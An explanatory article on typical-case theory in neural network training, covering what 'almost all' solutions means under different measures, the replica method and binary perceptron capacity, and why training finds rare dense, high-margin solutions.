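# Typical-case theory and atypical solutions in neural network training

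## What does it mean for a trained network to be typical?

Typical-case theory is the mathematical study of what almost all trained neural networks have in common. Much of it comes from statistical physics, whose methods predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. A result about almost all networks allows exceptions, and a network with dangerous behaviour might be one of them. The result's implications for these exceptions depend on what "almost all" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings in this field.

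A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines the entries of an input, such as an image, with the weights through a series of simple operations to produce an output, such as a label. The smallest example is the perceptron, which multiplies each of N input entries by its own weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum.

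Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that training, which sets a network's weights, requires an architecture (the arrangement of the operations), a dataset, a loss and a learning rule. The loss is a number measuring how badly the network performs on the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard learning rule, starts from random weights and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is one setting of the weights. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, compares this landscape to the energy landscape of a glassy magnet, which is rugged and full of local minima.

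A solution, or interpolator, is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. A network with far more weights than training examples usually has an enormous number of solutions, and a successful training run ends at or near one of them. Which one depends partly on the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs from the same seed can still differ slightly because some hardware does not always add numbers in the same order.

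### Four distributions

In philosophy of physics, Hubert's *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) calls a behaviour typical if almost all initial conditions of a system lead to it, and atypical if almost none do. "Almost all" is meaningful only relative to a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possibilities. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) raises the question of how to justify one measure over another. For a trained network, four distributions matter.

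| Distribution over | What varies | What stays fixed | Example of a typical-case statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | the training examples | the size of the network and the source of the data | almost every dataset of this size has a solution |
| Solutions, under the flat measure | the weights, with every solution equally likely | the dataset | almost every solution has nearly the same test error |
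| Training runs | the seed | the dataset, architecture and learning rule | almost every run ends with a test error near 3% |
| Inputs | the input to the network | the trained weights | the network labels almost every new image correctly |

Whether a network is typical also depends on the property being considered. Any single setting of the weights has almost no probability under the flat measure, so every network is atypical if the property is "has exactly these weights". Interesting properties are ones that many settings could share, such as a test error below 5%.

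Two of these distributions can differ greatly, as they do for a perceptron with 101 weights, each +1 or −1. Suppose the training set holds a single example, a list of 101 entries of +1 or −1 with the label +1. A solution is any setting of the weights that makes the weighted sum of the entries positive. The sum is never zero, because 101 is odd, and reversing all the weights reverses its sign, so exactly half of the 2^101 settings are solutions. Under the flat measure, more than 99% of solutions match the example in only 51 to 65 of the 101 entries. A crude learning rule that sets each weight equal to the corresponding entry of the example always produces the one solution that matches in all 101. That solution has probability 1 under the distribution over training runs and 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31, under the flat measure. The same holds for every possible example, so the difference is typical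 over datasets.

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied a more realistic case, perceptrons with continuous weights on data in which one hidden direction carries the signal. An example is two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each label. The error on new data depends only on the overlap between the weight vector and the hidden direction, and it falls as the overlap grows. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of solutions have nearly the same overlap if the constraint density α, the number of training examples divided by the number of weights, is small enough. Their theorem involves three kinds of randomness. It holds with high probability over datasets, the fraction of solutions is taken under the flat measure, and the error is a probability over new inputs.

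The theorem does not cover training runs, which give a different result. Chen and El Alaoui ran gradient descent and a convex optimisation procedure that pushes the weights towards the average of the labelled data, using 3,000 weights and 20 fresh datasets at each setting. At every constraint density tested, from 0.01 to about 1, both methods came closer to the hidden direction, on average, than the typical solution. Solutions this close make up an exponentially small fraction of all solutions, so gradient descent ordinarily finds solutions that are atypical under the flat measure. The gap between trained and typical solutions narrows as the number of examples grows and the set of solutions shrinks.

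Whether a trained network counts as typical can depend on the distribution over weights, even among reasonable distributions. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) sampled weights uniformly from the sphere. They did not expect another choice to change their main conclusions, because any reasonable distribution on the sphere gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under the uniform one. This gives little assurance in high dimensions, where the relevant sets have tiny but positive probability. For example, a fair coin and a coin with a 60% chance of heads both give positive probability to every sequence of 1,000 tosses. About 600 heads is typical for the biased coin, but the fair coin has less than a one in a billion chance of giving 600 or more.

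### Why large random systems look alike

Coin tosses also show why typical-case theory is possible. Hubert recalls a record of 10,000 tosses with 5,067 heads. That sequence was one of 2^10,000 possible sequences, but almost any other would have had nearly the same proportion of heads. In *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) argue that thermodynamics is simple for the same reason, since measuring a macroscopic quantity means averaging over a great many microscopic ones.

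Mathematicians call the general effect concentration of measure. A quantity that depends on many independent random variables, and is sufficiently regular, stays close to its median with overwhelming probability. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, gives a bound for the sphere. If a region covers half of a 1,000-dimensional sphere of radius one, points further than t from the region occupy at most a fraction 0.63 × exp(−999t²/2) of the surface, which is about one part in a billion for t = 0.2. Hence any quantity that changes by no more than the distance moved lies within 0.2 of its median on all but a tiny fraction of the sphere.

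Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its value in one large random system is almost always close to its average over all such systems. One large dataset can then represent the rest. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* gives the usual argument for the free energy, the quantity from which physicists derive a system's average properties. If a large system is cut into many large blocks, its free energy is the sum of the blocks' free energies plus a contribution from the boundaries, which becomes negligible as the system grows. The blocks are independent, so the central limit theorem applies and relative fluctuations shrink. This argument suits materials in which only neighbours interact. In a perceptron, every training example involves every weight, so no small boundary exists, and proofs need concentration inequalities instead. For instance, Chen and El Alaoui had to show that the overlap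 between two randomly chosen solutions concentrates, once the component along the hidden direction is set aside. Such an overlap is an order parameter, one of the few averaged quantities that a typical-case theory uses to describe a network.

The volume of the set of solutions does not self-average, but its logarithm does. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, explains that the volume behaves like a product of many random factors, which the logarithm turns into a sum. Suppose that each of 1,000 factors is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average of the product is exactly 1, but the logarithm divided by 1,000 is almost always near −0.144, so a typical product is around 10^−62. Extremely rare draws with very large products raise the average to 1, which makes it a poor guide to nearly every case. An average can also mislead when a quantity has two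 separate peaks, because it may lie between them, where no actual system is found.

### Rare and numerous at once

The volume or number of solutions grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of weights, so physicists describe it by an exponent. For a perceptron whose weights are all +1 or −1, the number of solutions is roughly exp(φN), where N is the number of weights and φ is the entropy per weight. Physicists calculate φ with the replica method, which was first developed for disordered magnets. When N is large, a small difference in φ greatly changes the number of solutions.

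Suppose that a network with N weights has exp(0.30N) ordinary solutions and exp(0.25N) solutions of a special kind. As N grows, the special solutions become more numerous but less typical, because their ratio to ordinary solutions is exp(−0.05N). With 100 weights, that ratio is about 1 in 150. With 1,000 weights, it is exp(−50), or about 2 in 10^22, so no feasible amount of uniform sampling would find a special solution, even though there are exp(250) of them, a number with 109 digits.

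In Malatesta's account, solutions with a larger margin, meaning that they tolerate more noise in the inputs, are exponentially rarer than solutions in general. In the perceptron with ±1 weights, so are solutions with others close by. Training can still reach such rare solutions. Suppose ordinary solutions outnumber special ones by a factor of exp(0.05N), but a learning rule is exp(0.06N) times as likely to end at any given special solution as at any given ordinary one. Training would then end at a special solution exp(0.01N) times as often as at an ordinary one, or about 22,000 times as often at N = 1,000. Such a bias is plausible because effective learning algorithms do not sample solutions uniformly, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural networks*, and seem to favour rare regions dense with solutions.

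### Unusual behaviour, rare networks and rare inputs

Whether a behaviour is atypical depends only on a distribution, such as the distribution over training runs, and not on whether it surprises people or differs from what other systems do. Suppose that every network trained on a certain collection of handwritten digits misreads a seven with a crossbar. The error may astonish the engineers, but it is typical over training runs, and training again with another seed will not remove it. A dangerous behaviour could also be typical, in which case a typical-case theory might in principle predict it, if the theory covered the behaviour and used the distribution of actual training runs.

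A failure can also be rare because few networks have the fault or because few inputs trigger it. One training procedure might produce a faulty network once in 10,000 runs, with that network failing on 1% of inputs and the others never failing. Another might produce only networks that fail on one input in a million. Averaged over runs and inputs, both procedures have a failure rate of one in a million, but the practical problems differ. Testing the first procedure's faulty network on 1,000 random inputs would almost certainly expose the fault, and retraining would very probably produce a sound network. The same test on a network from the second procedure would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, and retraining would not help.

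Deployment widens the difference. A company that trains one network and uses it 100 million times samples one training run and 100 million inputs. It should expect about 100 failures from the rare-input fault. The rare-network fault will very probably cause none, but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing about a million. Running many copies of the same weights doesn't sample more networks. A rare network can also fail only on rare inputs, in which case neither a random test nor a small sample of training runs is likely to reveal the fault.

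### Average case and worst case

Guarantees in classical learning theory often cover every network a learner could have chosen. The standard tool, uniform convergence, bounds the largest gap between training error and true error over a class of functions. Typical-case theory makes sharper predictions by leaving out the exceptions, as does the programme that Simon and colleagues call "learning mechanics".

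Theisen and colleagues measured how much typical and bad solutions can differ in test accuracy. They studied linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 784 weights and 350 training images, and drew 10,000 solutions approximately from the flat measure. Nearly all of them labelled at least 95% of the test images correctly. To find bad solutions, the researchers added misleading points, built from sign-reversed training data, and trained a classifier on the enlarged set. This classifier also fit the original 350 images, so it solved the original problem, but its test accuracy was close to zero.

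Any valid worst-case bound for this class must allow for the bad classifier, so it provides almost no information about the other solutions. The sample of 10,000 gives no sign that the bad classifier exists, and a sample of that size can't be expected to include any kind of solution much rarer than one in several thousand. Yet the bad classifier was not hard to reach, because ordinary gradient descent found it once the misleading points were in the training set.

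Theisen and colleagues concluded that good classifiers are abundant, whereas Chen and El Alaoui found them exceedingly rare. The disagreement comes partly from the data. The earlier theoretical analysis relied on an assumption that holds only if the two classes move further apart as the dimension grows, while the later proof keeps their separation fixed. The standard of comparison also differs, and most solutions can be far better than the worst one but still worse than the one gradient descent returns.

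Chen and El Alaoui also give a large deviation principle, which falls between an average-case and a worst-case result because it describes poor solutions as well as typical ones. For each level of overlap with the hidden direction, it gives the exponential rate at which the share of solutions near that level shrinks as the network grows. These shares are computed under the flat measure, which gradient descent does not sample from, so they do not give the probability that a training run will end badly.

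## What does the replica method say about typical solutions?

The replica method calculates how many solutions a typical dataset has, and how similar those solutions are, under the flat measure. Elizabeth Gardner applied it to neural networks in the late 1980s. The best-studied case is the binary perceptron, whose N weights are each +1 or −1. For decades, most beliefs about this model rested on calculations that nobody could make rigorous. Several of the main beliefs were proved only in 2026.

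### Two ways to label the data

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) describes the two standard ways of generating a training set for the binary perceptron. In both, the input entries are independent Gaussian variables. In the storage setting, each label is random, with both values equally likely, so the examples follow no rule and the perceptron can only memorise them. The central quantity is the storage capacity, the largest constraint density α at which a typical dataset has a solution.

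In the teacher-student setting, a perceptron with random ±1 weights, the teacher, labels the inputs. A second perceptron, the student, must fit those labels without access to the teacher's weights. At least one solution always exists, because the teacher's weights fit every example. The student's error on new inputs is also meaningful, because the labels follow a rule.

In the storage setting, we can multiply each input by its label without changing the distribution of the inputs. A solution is then a weight vector that gives every example a positive weighted sum. Dividing this sum by √N gives a number z that, for any fixed weights, follows the standard Gaussian distribution. A perceptron with margin κ must satisfy z ≥ κ for every example, and the ordinary perceptron has κ = 0.

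### Gardner's calculation

Gardner started with the size of the set of solutions. For continuous weights on a sphere, this is a volume, now known as the Gardner volume. For binary weights, it is the number of solutions, Z. The calculation averages log Z over datasets because log Z is self-averaging and Z is not.

Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, but averages of powers are often easy. The replica identity connects the two:

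average of log Z = limit, as n → 0, of (1/n) × log(average of Z^n)

It holds because Z^n is close to 1 + n log Z when n is small. When n is a whole number, Z^n counts ordered lists of n solutions to the same dataset. Physicists call each solution in such a list a replica.

To average this count, we fix n weight vectors and find the probability that a random example fits all of them. Each vector has its own value of z on the example. The correlation between two of these values equals the overlap of the two vectors, which is the average product of their weights over the N positions. Identical vectors have overlap 1, and vectors that differ in half their positions have overlap 0. For two vectors with overlap q, the probability that both give a positive z is 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π), which is 1/4 at q = 0, 1/3 at q = 1/2 and 1/2 at q = 1. The examples are independent, so the probability that both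 vectors fit the whole dataset is this probability raised to the power αN.

The next step is to add up these probabilities over all lists of n weight vectors, grouped by their overlaps. Lists with high overlaps are more likely to consist entirely of solutions, but there are fewer of them. Both the number of lists and the probability are exponential in N, so for large N a single pattern of overlaps contributes nearly the whole sum. The saddle-point approximation keeps only that pattern, which reduces a problem about 2^N weight vectors and αN random examples to one about n(n−1)/2 overlaps.

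Finally, n has to go to zero, which requires a pattern of overlaps that makes sense for fractional n. The simplest choice, called replica symmetry, gives every pair of replicas the same overlap q. The entropy per weight φ is then the stationary value of

φ = E log[2 cosh(t√r)] + α E log H((κ − t√q)/√(1 − q)) − r(1 − q)/2

with respect to q and an auxiliary number r. Here t is a standard Gaussian variable, E is the average over t, and H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds x. The first term comes from the freedom of the weights and the second from the examples, which reduce the number of solutions. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, arrive at the same expression by another route, in which they add a weight or an example to a large system and calculate the change. Making the expression stationary gives two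 equations. One is q = E tanh²(t√r), and the other gives r in terms of q and α. Solving them for κ = 0 gives the following values.

| Constraint density α | Overlap q of two random solutions | Share of weights in which they differ | Entropy per weight of a typical dataset | Logarithm of the average number of solutions, per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 34% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
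| 0.833 | 0.56 | 22% | 0 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, a typical dataset therefore has roughly 10^136 solutions, while the average over datasets is roughly 10^150.

### Replica symmetry and its breaking

Replica symmetry means that two solutions drawn independently from the flat measure almost always have the same overlap. This fails if, for instance, a few large clusters hold most of the solutions, because two random solutions then have a high overlap if they share a cluster and a lower one if they do not. One-step replica symmetry breaking describes this case with the two overlaps and a third number m, where 1 − m is the probability that two random solutions share a cluster. Clusters can also contain smaller clusters, which Giorgio Parisi's full theory, developed for magnets, describes by replacing the single overlap with a function.

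Some failures of a replica-symmetric calculation can be detected from its own results. The entropy may be negative, which is impossible when the weights are discrete and solutions exist, or the stationary point may be unstable to small departures from symmetry. In *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019) found this instability for κ above about 0.817 in a variant of the binary perceptron that requires |z| ≥ κ. They tried one-step replica symmetry breaking in that range and concluded that the exact capacity requires full replica symmetry breaking.

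The physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted in 1989 that the solutions of the ordinary binary perceptron form exponentially many clusters, each so small that its entropy per weight is zero. Physicists call this frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking. The replica-symmetric formula still gives the right count because two random solutions almost never share a cluster, so nearly all pairs have the same overlap.

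The replica method has several gaps as a proof. The average of Z^n at whole numbers n does not, in general, determine its value at fractional n. The calculation also takes N to infinity before taking n to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order, and it does not guarantee that the assumed pattern of overlaps is correct. For n between 0 and 1, the number of pairs of replicas, n(n−1)/2, is negative. The dominant pattern is then no longer simply the one that makes the sum largest, so the formula uses a stationary value.

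Recent proofs avoid these steps. Chen and Mourrat (2026) report in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* that OpenAI published formulas in September 2026 for the free energy of perceptrons with binary weights and with weights on a sphere, valid at every constraint density and temperature. At positive temperature, the model penalises misclassified examples instead of forbidding them. Franchini and colleagues found that the binary formula uses the same expression as their own. OpenAI's theorem optimises this expression over every overlap pattern of Parisi's type, so within the theorem's range there is no need to guess whether replica symmetry breaks.

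### The capacity of the binary perceptron

The entropy in the table reaches zero at a constraint density of about 0.833. Krauth and Mézard identified this point as the storage capacity. Gardner and Bernard Derrida had earlier obtained a different value from the replica calculation, and Aubin and colleagues note that their value contradicted an elementary upper bound.

That bound comes from the average number of solutions. A given weight vector fits each randomly labelled example with probability 1/2, so the average of Z is 2^N × 2^(−αN), which tends to zero as N grows when α is above 1. The probability that any solution exists cannot exceed this average, so it tends to zero too. Between 0.833 and 1, however, the average is misleading because a typical dataset has no solution. At α = 0.9 and N = 1,000, for example, the average is 2^100, or about 10^30.

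*Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) attributes the discrepancy to the centre of the solution set, which is the average of all solution vectors. This centre differs between datasets and usually lies far from zero. Rare datasets that put it in an exceptional place have enormous numbers of solutions and dominate the average over datasets. The remedy is to fix an approximate centre first and then average only over datasets compatible with it.

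Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, used a version of this idea to show that solutions exist below Krauth and Mézard's threshold. Huang proved that they disappear above it. Each proof assumed that an explicit function has its maximum where it appears in numerical plots. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both assumptions with computer arithmetic that rigorously bounds rounding errors. The replica prediction of 1989 was therefore correct, and the capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

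In the teacher-student setting, the corresponding threshold is about 1.25. Zecchina and Perrupato report that a typical dataset has exponentially many solutions below this threshold and only the teacher above it. Before the labels are known, every weight vector is equally likely to be the teacher, so, given the dataset, the teacher has the same distribution as a random solution. The typical overlap between a solution and the teacher therefore equals the typical overlap q between two solutions. A student with overlap q mislabels a fraction arccos(q)/π of new inputs, so an overlap of 0.5 means an error of one third. Above the threshold, the flat measure contains only the teacher, so the error is zero.

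### A model that averages can solve

The symmetric binary perceptron replaces the condition z ≥ κ with |z| ≤ κ. If a weight vector is a solution, the vector with every sign reversed is too, so the centre of the solution set is zero. This removes the fluctuation that makes averages misleading in the original model, and a short calculation gives the capacity without replicas.

Let p be the probability that a standard Gaussian lies between −κ and κ. A fixed weight vector satisfies all αN constraints with probability p^(αN), so the average number of solutions is

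2^N × p^(αN) = exp(N(log 2 + α log p)).

The exponent is zero at α = −log 2 / log p. Above this density, the average number of solutions tends to zero, and so does the probability that any solution exists. For κ = 1, p is about 0.683 and the threshold is about 1.816. With 1,000 weights, the average is about 10^135 at α = 1 and about 10^−14 at α = 1.9.

This first-moment argument gives only an upper bound on the capacity, since a large average could again come from a few exceptional datasets. To rule that out, Aubin and colleagues calculated the average of Z², which counts ordered pairs of solutions. The probability that at least one solution exists is at least the square of the average of Z, divided by the average of Z². Below the threshold, the average of Z² is dominated by pairs of weight vectors that differ in about half their positions, which behave almost independently. The ratio therefore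 stays above a positive constant as N grows. Their proof depended on a numerical hypothesis about the shape of one function, but other mathematicians later established the capacity.

The same calculation shows that two typical solutions drawn at random differ in about half their weights, and that the expected number of solutions close to a given one is tiny. Aubin and colleagues conjectured from this that the symmetric model has the frozen structure that Krauth and Mézard had predicted for the original model.

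### Isolated typical solutions

Krauth and Mézard's calculation allowed for clusters of many solutions, as long as the number in each cluster was less than exponential in N. In 2013 and 2014, Haiping Huang, Michael Wong and Yoshiyuki Kabashima calculated how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical one. Their stronger conclusion was that getting from a typical solution to any other requires changing at least a fixed fraction of the weights. Zecchina and Perrupato compare the resulting landscape to a golf course, with holes far apart on flat ground.

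A calculation for one weight vector shows why neighbouring solutions are so rare. Suppose that a binary perceptron has 10,000 weights and that a certain weight vector fits all 5,000 training examples. Reversing one weight changes each weighted sum only slightly, so it makes any particular example incorrect with a probability of about 0.0064. The probability that the new vector still fits all 5,000 examples is about 10^−14. There are 10,000 weights to choose from, so the probability that any single reversal gives another solution is about one in seven billion. Reversing k weights allows many more combinations, but the probability that a given combination gives a solution falls roughly as exp(−c√(kN)), where N is the number of weights and c is a positive constant. This fall outweighs the growth in combinations as long as k is a small enough fraction of N. At this constraint density of 0.5,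 the argument excludes other solutions that differ in up to about 0.2% of the weights.

In this reasoning, we fix the weight vector first and then draw a random dataset that the vector fits. Mathematicians call this the planted model. Data in the teacher-student setting are actually generated this way, with the teacher as the fixed vector. The teacher is distributed like a random solution, so typical solutions in that setting are isolated too.

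In the storage setting, nobody plants a solution. A dataset with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to arise in the planted model, so planting favours datasets with unusually many solutions, and an event that is rare in the planted model need not be rare for ordinary datasets. For the symmetric perceptron, Perkins and Xu solved this problem by showing that log Z stays within order log N of the logarithm of Z's average. Abbe, Li and Sly gave a different proof, showing that if an event's probability vanishes in one model, it also vanishes in the other. Neither approach works for the original perceptron, where the typical Z is exponentially smaller than its average.

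Gong and Li solved the problem for both models in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (October 2026). They draw the number of examples from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of examples that rule out different sets of weight vectors independent. Because of this independence, and because each example can only remove solutions, a standard correlation inequality bounds the number of close pairs. The proof does not require knowing how much Z fluctuates.

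Their theorem holds at every positive constraint density and every margin. It gives positive constants δ and c such that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N) over datasets, all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of solutions have no other solution within δN weight changes. Solutions with a very close neighbour account for the √N rate, so the exceptions are not exponentially rare in N. Solutions with exponentially many others within δN changes make up a fraction that is exponentially small in N. The theorem is therefore compatible with the rare dense regions that other replica calculations, based on local entropy, had predicted.

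At α = 0.5 in the storage setting, two solutions drawn at random differ in about 34% of their weights. The theorem that typical solutions are isolated concerns a different distance, the one between a typical solution and its nearest other solution, which may be much smaller. The constant δ depends on the constraint density, and the theorem gives no numerical value for it.

### Deeper networks

The perceptron has a single layer of weights. In the 1990s, physicists extended replica calculations to networks with a few hidden neurons, the units between input and output, but these networks can represent only a limited range of functions. Other solvable models fixed the early layers at random values, removed the nonlinear operations, or made the layers extremely wide, a limit with its own body of theory.

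*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analysed networks without these restrictions. The networks have any fixed number of hidden layers, each with a width proportional to the number of inputs, d, so the number of weights grows as d². The number of training examples also grows as d², and in this regime the data can force a network to learn specific features of the task. Barbier and colleagues point out that large language models also have comparable numbers of weights and training tokens, although the architecture and data of these models are far more complicated.

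A teacher network with random weights and the same architecture as the student generates the training data by labeling Gaussian inputs, with added noise in the main example. The student is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible use of the data given the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights themselves. The calculation gives the student's error on new inputs and the order parameters that describe how closely its weights match the teacher's.

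With little data, the student captures only coarse features of the teacher. Once it has enough, it undergoes a specialisation transition, in which individual hidden neurons begin to match individual neurons of the teacher. In a deep network, the transition happens one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Neurons within a layer can specialise at different amounts of data. Deeper teachers require more data.

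Barbier and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of a network with one hidden layer, 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons. Their sampling procedure started close to the teacher's weights, so these simulations test the best achievable error but not whether a learner starting from random weights would reach it. In separate experiments, practical training algorithms could get stuck at worse solutions that the theory also describes. Whether this happened depended on the teacher, particularly on whether its output weights were discrete. The theory covers only the end result of ideal learning, not the course of training.

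### Assumptions about data and sampling

Some of these results depend little on the exact distribution of the inputs. Shmalo proved the capacity of 0.833 for any independent entries with mean zero, unit variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant scale. This includes entries that are +1 or −1. Gong and Li needed only independence, mean zero and unit variance. Independence is still a strong assumption, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph or words in a sentence depend on each other. The labels are artificial too. They are random in the storage setting, and in the teacher-student setting they are constructed so that an exact solution exists. The thresholds of 0.833 and 1.25 differ only because of this choice of labels.

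The results also describe large networks at a fixed constraint density. Gong and Li's theorem applies when N is sufficiently large, but the proof does not specify how large N must be for a given problem.

The sampling assumption matters most for trained networks. A "typical" solution is drawn from the flat measure for the perceptron and from the Bayesian posterior for the deep networks of Barbier and colleagues. The posterior weights each network by its prior probability and by how well it explains the noisy labels. Neither distribution comes from a model of gradient descent, and Zecchina and Perrupato attribute the success of efficient algorithms in the binary perceptron to the minority of solutions that are not isolated.

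## Can rare solutions matter more than typical ones?

Almost every solution of the binary perceptron is isolated, so an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should rarely find a solution. Monte Carlo algorithms designed to sample from the flat measure do get stuck. Yet several other algorithms, including some very simple ones, find solutions quickly even when the network is large. The leading explanation is that these algorithms end in dense regions of solutions, which calculations based on the flat measure miss because they hold a vanishing share of all solutions.

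### Algorithms that succeed against expectation

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, listed four algorithms that appear to solve large binary perceptrons in the storage setting in time almost proportional to the size of the problem. Two of them pass messages between weights and training examples and gradually push each weight towards a definite value. They work up to a constraint density α of about 0.74 or 0.75, compared with a storage capacity of 0.833. The other two are cruder, giving each weight a few internal states and updating it using only local information, but they reach about 0.69.

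The researchers then started from a solution that one of these algorithms had returned at α = 0.4 and repeatedly reversed a random weight, keeping only changes that led to another solution. These walks reached solutions that differed from the starting point in a fixed fraction of the weights. From a typical solution, no single reversal leads to another solution, so the walk could not begin. The estimated number of solutions at each distance from the starting point was also much larger than the replica prediction for a typical solution.

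In the teacher-student setting, the same estimate did match that prediction when the researchers started from the teacher's weights. The estimation method was therefore unlikely to be at fault, and the algorithms were finding a different kind of solution.

### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

For a solution W, let 𝒩(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from W in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy of W at distance d is log 𝒩(W, d) divided by N, the number of weights. It cannot exceed

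h(d) = −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d),

which is its value if every weight vector at that distance is a solution. At d = 0.01, this ceiling is about 0.056.

Averaging the local entropy over the flat measure describes the surroundings of typical solutions only. To reach the others, Baldassi and colleagues replaced the ordinary count of solutions with a weighted one:

Z(d, y) = sum of 𝒩(W, d)^y over all solutions W.

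Every solution counts equally at y = 0, and solutions with many neighbours count for more as y increases. The tilted free energy is F(d, y) = −log Z(d, y)/(Ny), averaged over datasets.

Suppose that exp(0.30N) ordinary solutions each have exp(0.01N) neighbours at a given distance, while exp(0.10N) special solutions each have exp(0.05N). If each solution is weighted by its number of neighbours raised to the power y, the ordinary solutions contribute exp((0.30 + 0.01y)N) to the sum and the special ones contribute exp((0.10 + 0.05y)N). For y above 5, the special solutions dominate the sum, although they make up only a fraction of about exp(−0.20N) of all solutions.

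In general, there may be exp(NΣ(s)) solutions with local entropy s. For large N, log Z(d, y)/N is then the maximum of Σ(s) + ys over s. The value of s at the maximum is the internal entropy, S_I, which measures how many neighbours the selected solutions have. The corresponding value of Σ is the external entropy, S_E, which measures how many such solutions there are. Both follow from the free energy:

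S_I = −∂(yF)/∂y and S_E = −y(F + S_I).

Raising y selects rarer solutions with denser surroundings, so S_E falls. Because S_E cannot be negative, Baldassi and colleagues raised y until S_E reached zero, separately for each α and d. This selects the solutions with the densest surroundings that the calculation can consistently describe.

They calculated the average of log Z(d, y) with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. The calculation required nine order parameters in the storage setting and 13 in the teacher-student setting, including the overlap between two reference solutions and the overlap between two neighbours of the same reference.

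At every α below capacity, the densest solutions had positive local entropy at all sufficiently small distances. Near zero distance, the local entropy nearly reached its upper bound h(d), so almost every weight vector near the centre of such a region is a solution. The dense core shrinks as α grows and vanishes at capacity.

The curve changes shape at a density that Baldassi and colleagues call α_U, about 0.77 in the storage setting and 1.1 in the teacher-student setting. Below α_U, the local entropy rises steadily with distance until typical solutions dominate the count. Above it, the curve first develops a dip and then a gap. Baldassi and colleagues speculated that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below α_U, which breaks into isolated pieces above it. The replica-symmetric formula is inconsistent in part of the range above α_U, so it cannot be used to determine what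 happens there.

The theory also led to a new algorithm. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, makes random changes and gradually becomes less likely to accept those that increase the number of training errors. Baldassi and colleagues replaced the error count with an estimate of the local entropy. Their version solved problems up to at least α = 0.65, and at α = 0.3 the number of steps grew roughly as N^1.2. Standard simulated annealing often got stuck even at low α.

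### Dense regions form around high-margin solutions

A solution with margin κ has a weighted sum z ≥ κ on every example. Suppose one example has z = 0.8, and we reverse the signs of 1% of the weights at random. The new sum is approximately 0.98 × 0.8 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. The probability that it becomes negative, which would be an error, is about 4 in 100,000. For an example with z = 0.1, the probability is 31%. A solution with a large margin therefore has many more neighbours that also fit the data than one with a small margin.

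*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) traced the dense regions to high-margin solutions, which are rare but concentrate in particular parts of weight space. Solutions with progressively smaller margins surround each high-margin solution, and together they merge into regions that extend over long distances.

The symmetric binary perceptron, which requires |z| ≤ κ, allows a more explicit calculation. A smaller κ is a stricter requirement here, so a high-margin solution is one that satisfies |z| ≤ κ₀ for some κ₀ below κ. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, studied the surroundings of solutions drawn from the flat measure at κ₀. When α is small, the number of solutions at the looser requirement κ and distance d has exponent

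h(d) + α E log P(|mz₀ + √(1 − m²) g| ≤ κ),

wherever this is positive. Here m = 1 − 2d, z₀ is the reference solution's weighted sum on an example, and g is a standard Gaussian. P averages over g, and E over z₀. The first term counts all weight vectors at distance d, and the second accounts for those that the examples rule out. The proof assumes that the local entropy concentrates around its mean, which the researchers did not prove.

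The reference solutions are typical at κ₀, where they are isolated from one another, but atypical at κ, where exponentially many other solutions can surround them. Whether a weight vector is typical therefore depends on which requirement defines the flat measure.

### Why dense solutions generalise better

In the teacher-student setting, Baldassi and colleagues found in 2015 that algorithms returned solutions with lower error on new inputs than typical solutions. These errors closely matched the replica prediction for solutions in dense regions.

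Averaging is part of the explanation. If typical solutions have overlap q = 0.5 with one another, each mislabels a third of new inputs. Averaging a great many of them partly cancels their individual errors. The cosine of the angle between the average and the teacher is √q, or about 0.71, which corresponds to an error of 25%. The average is not itself a vector of +1s and −1s, but a solution in a dense region comes closer to that error rate than a typical solution does.

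Tolerance to noise may also help. Zecchina and Perrupato point out that a network that generalises well should treat a new input much like a similar training example, and high-margin solutions do so.

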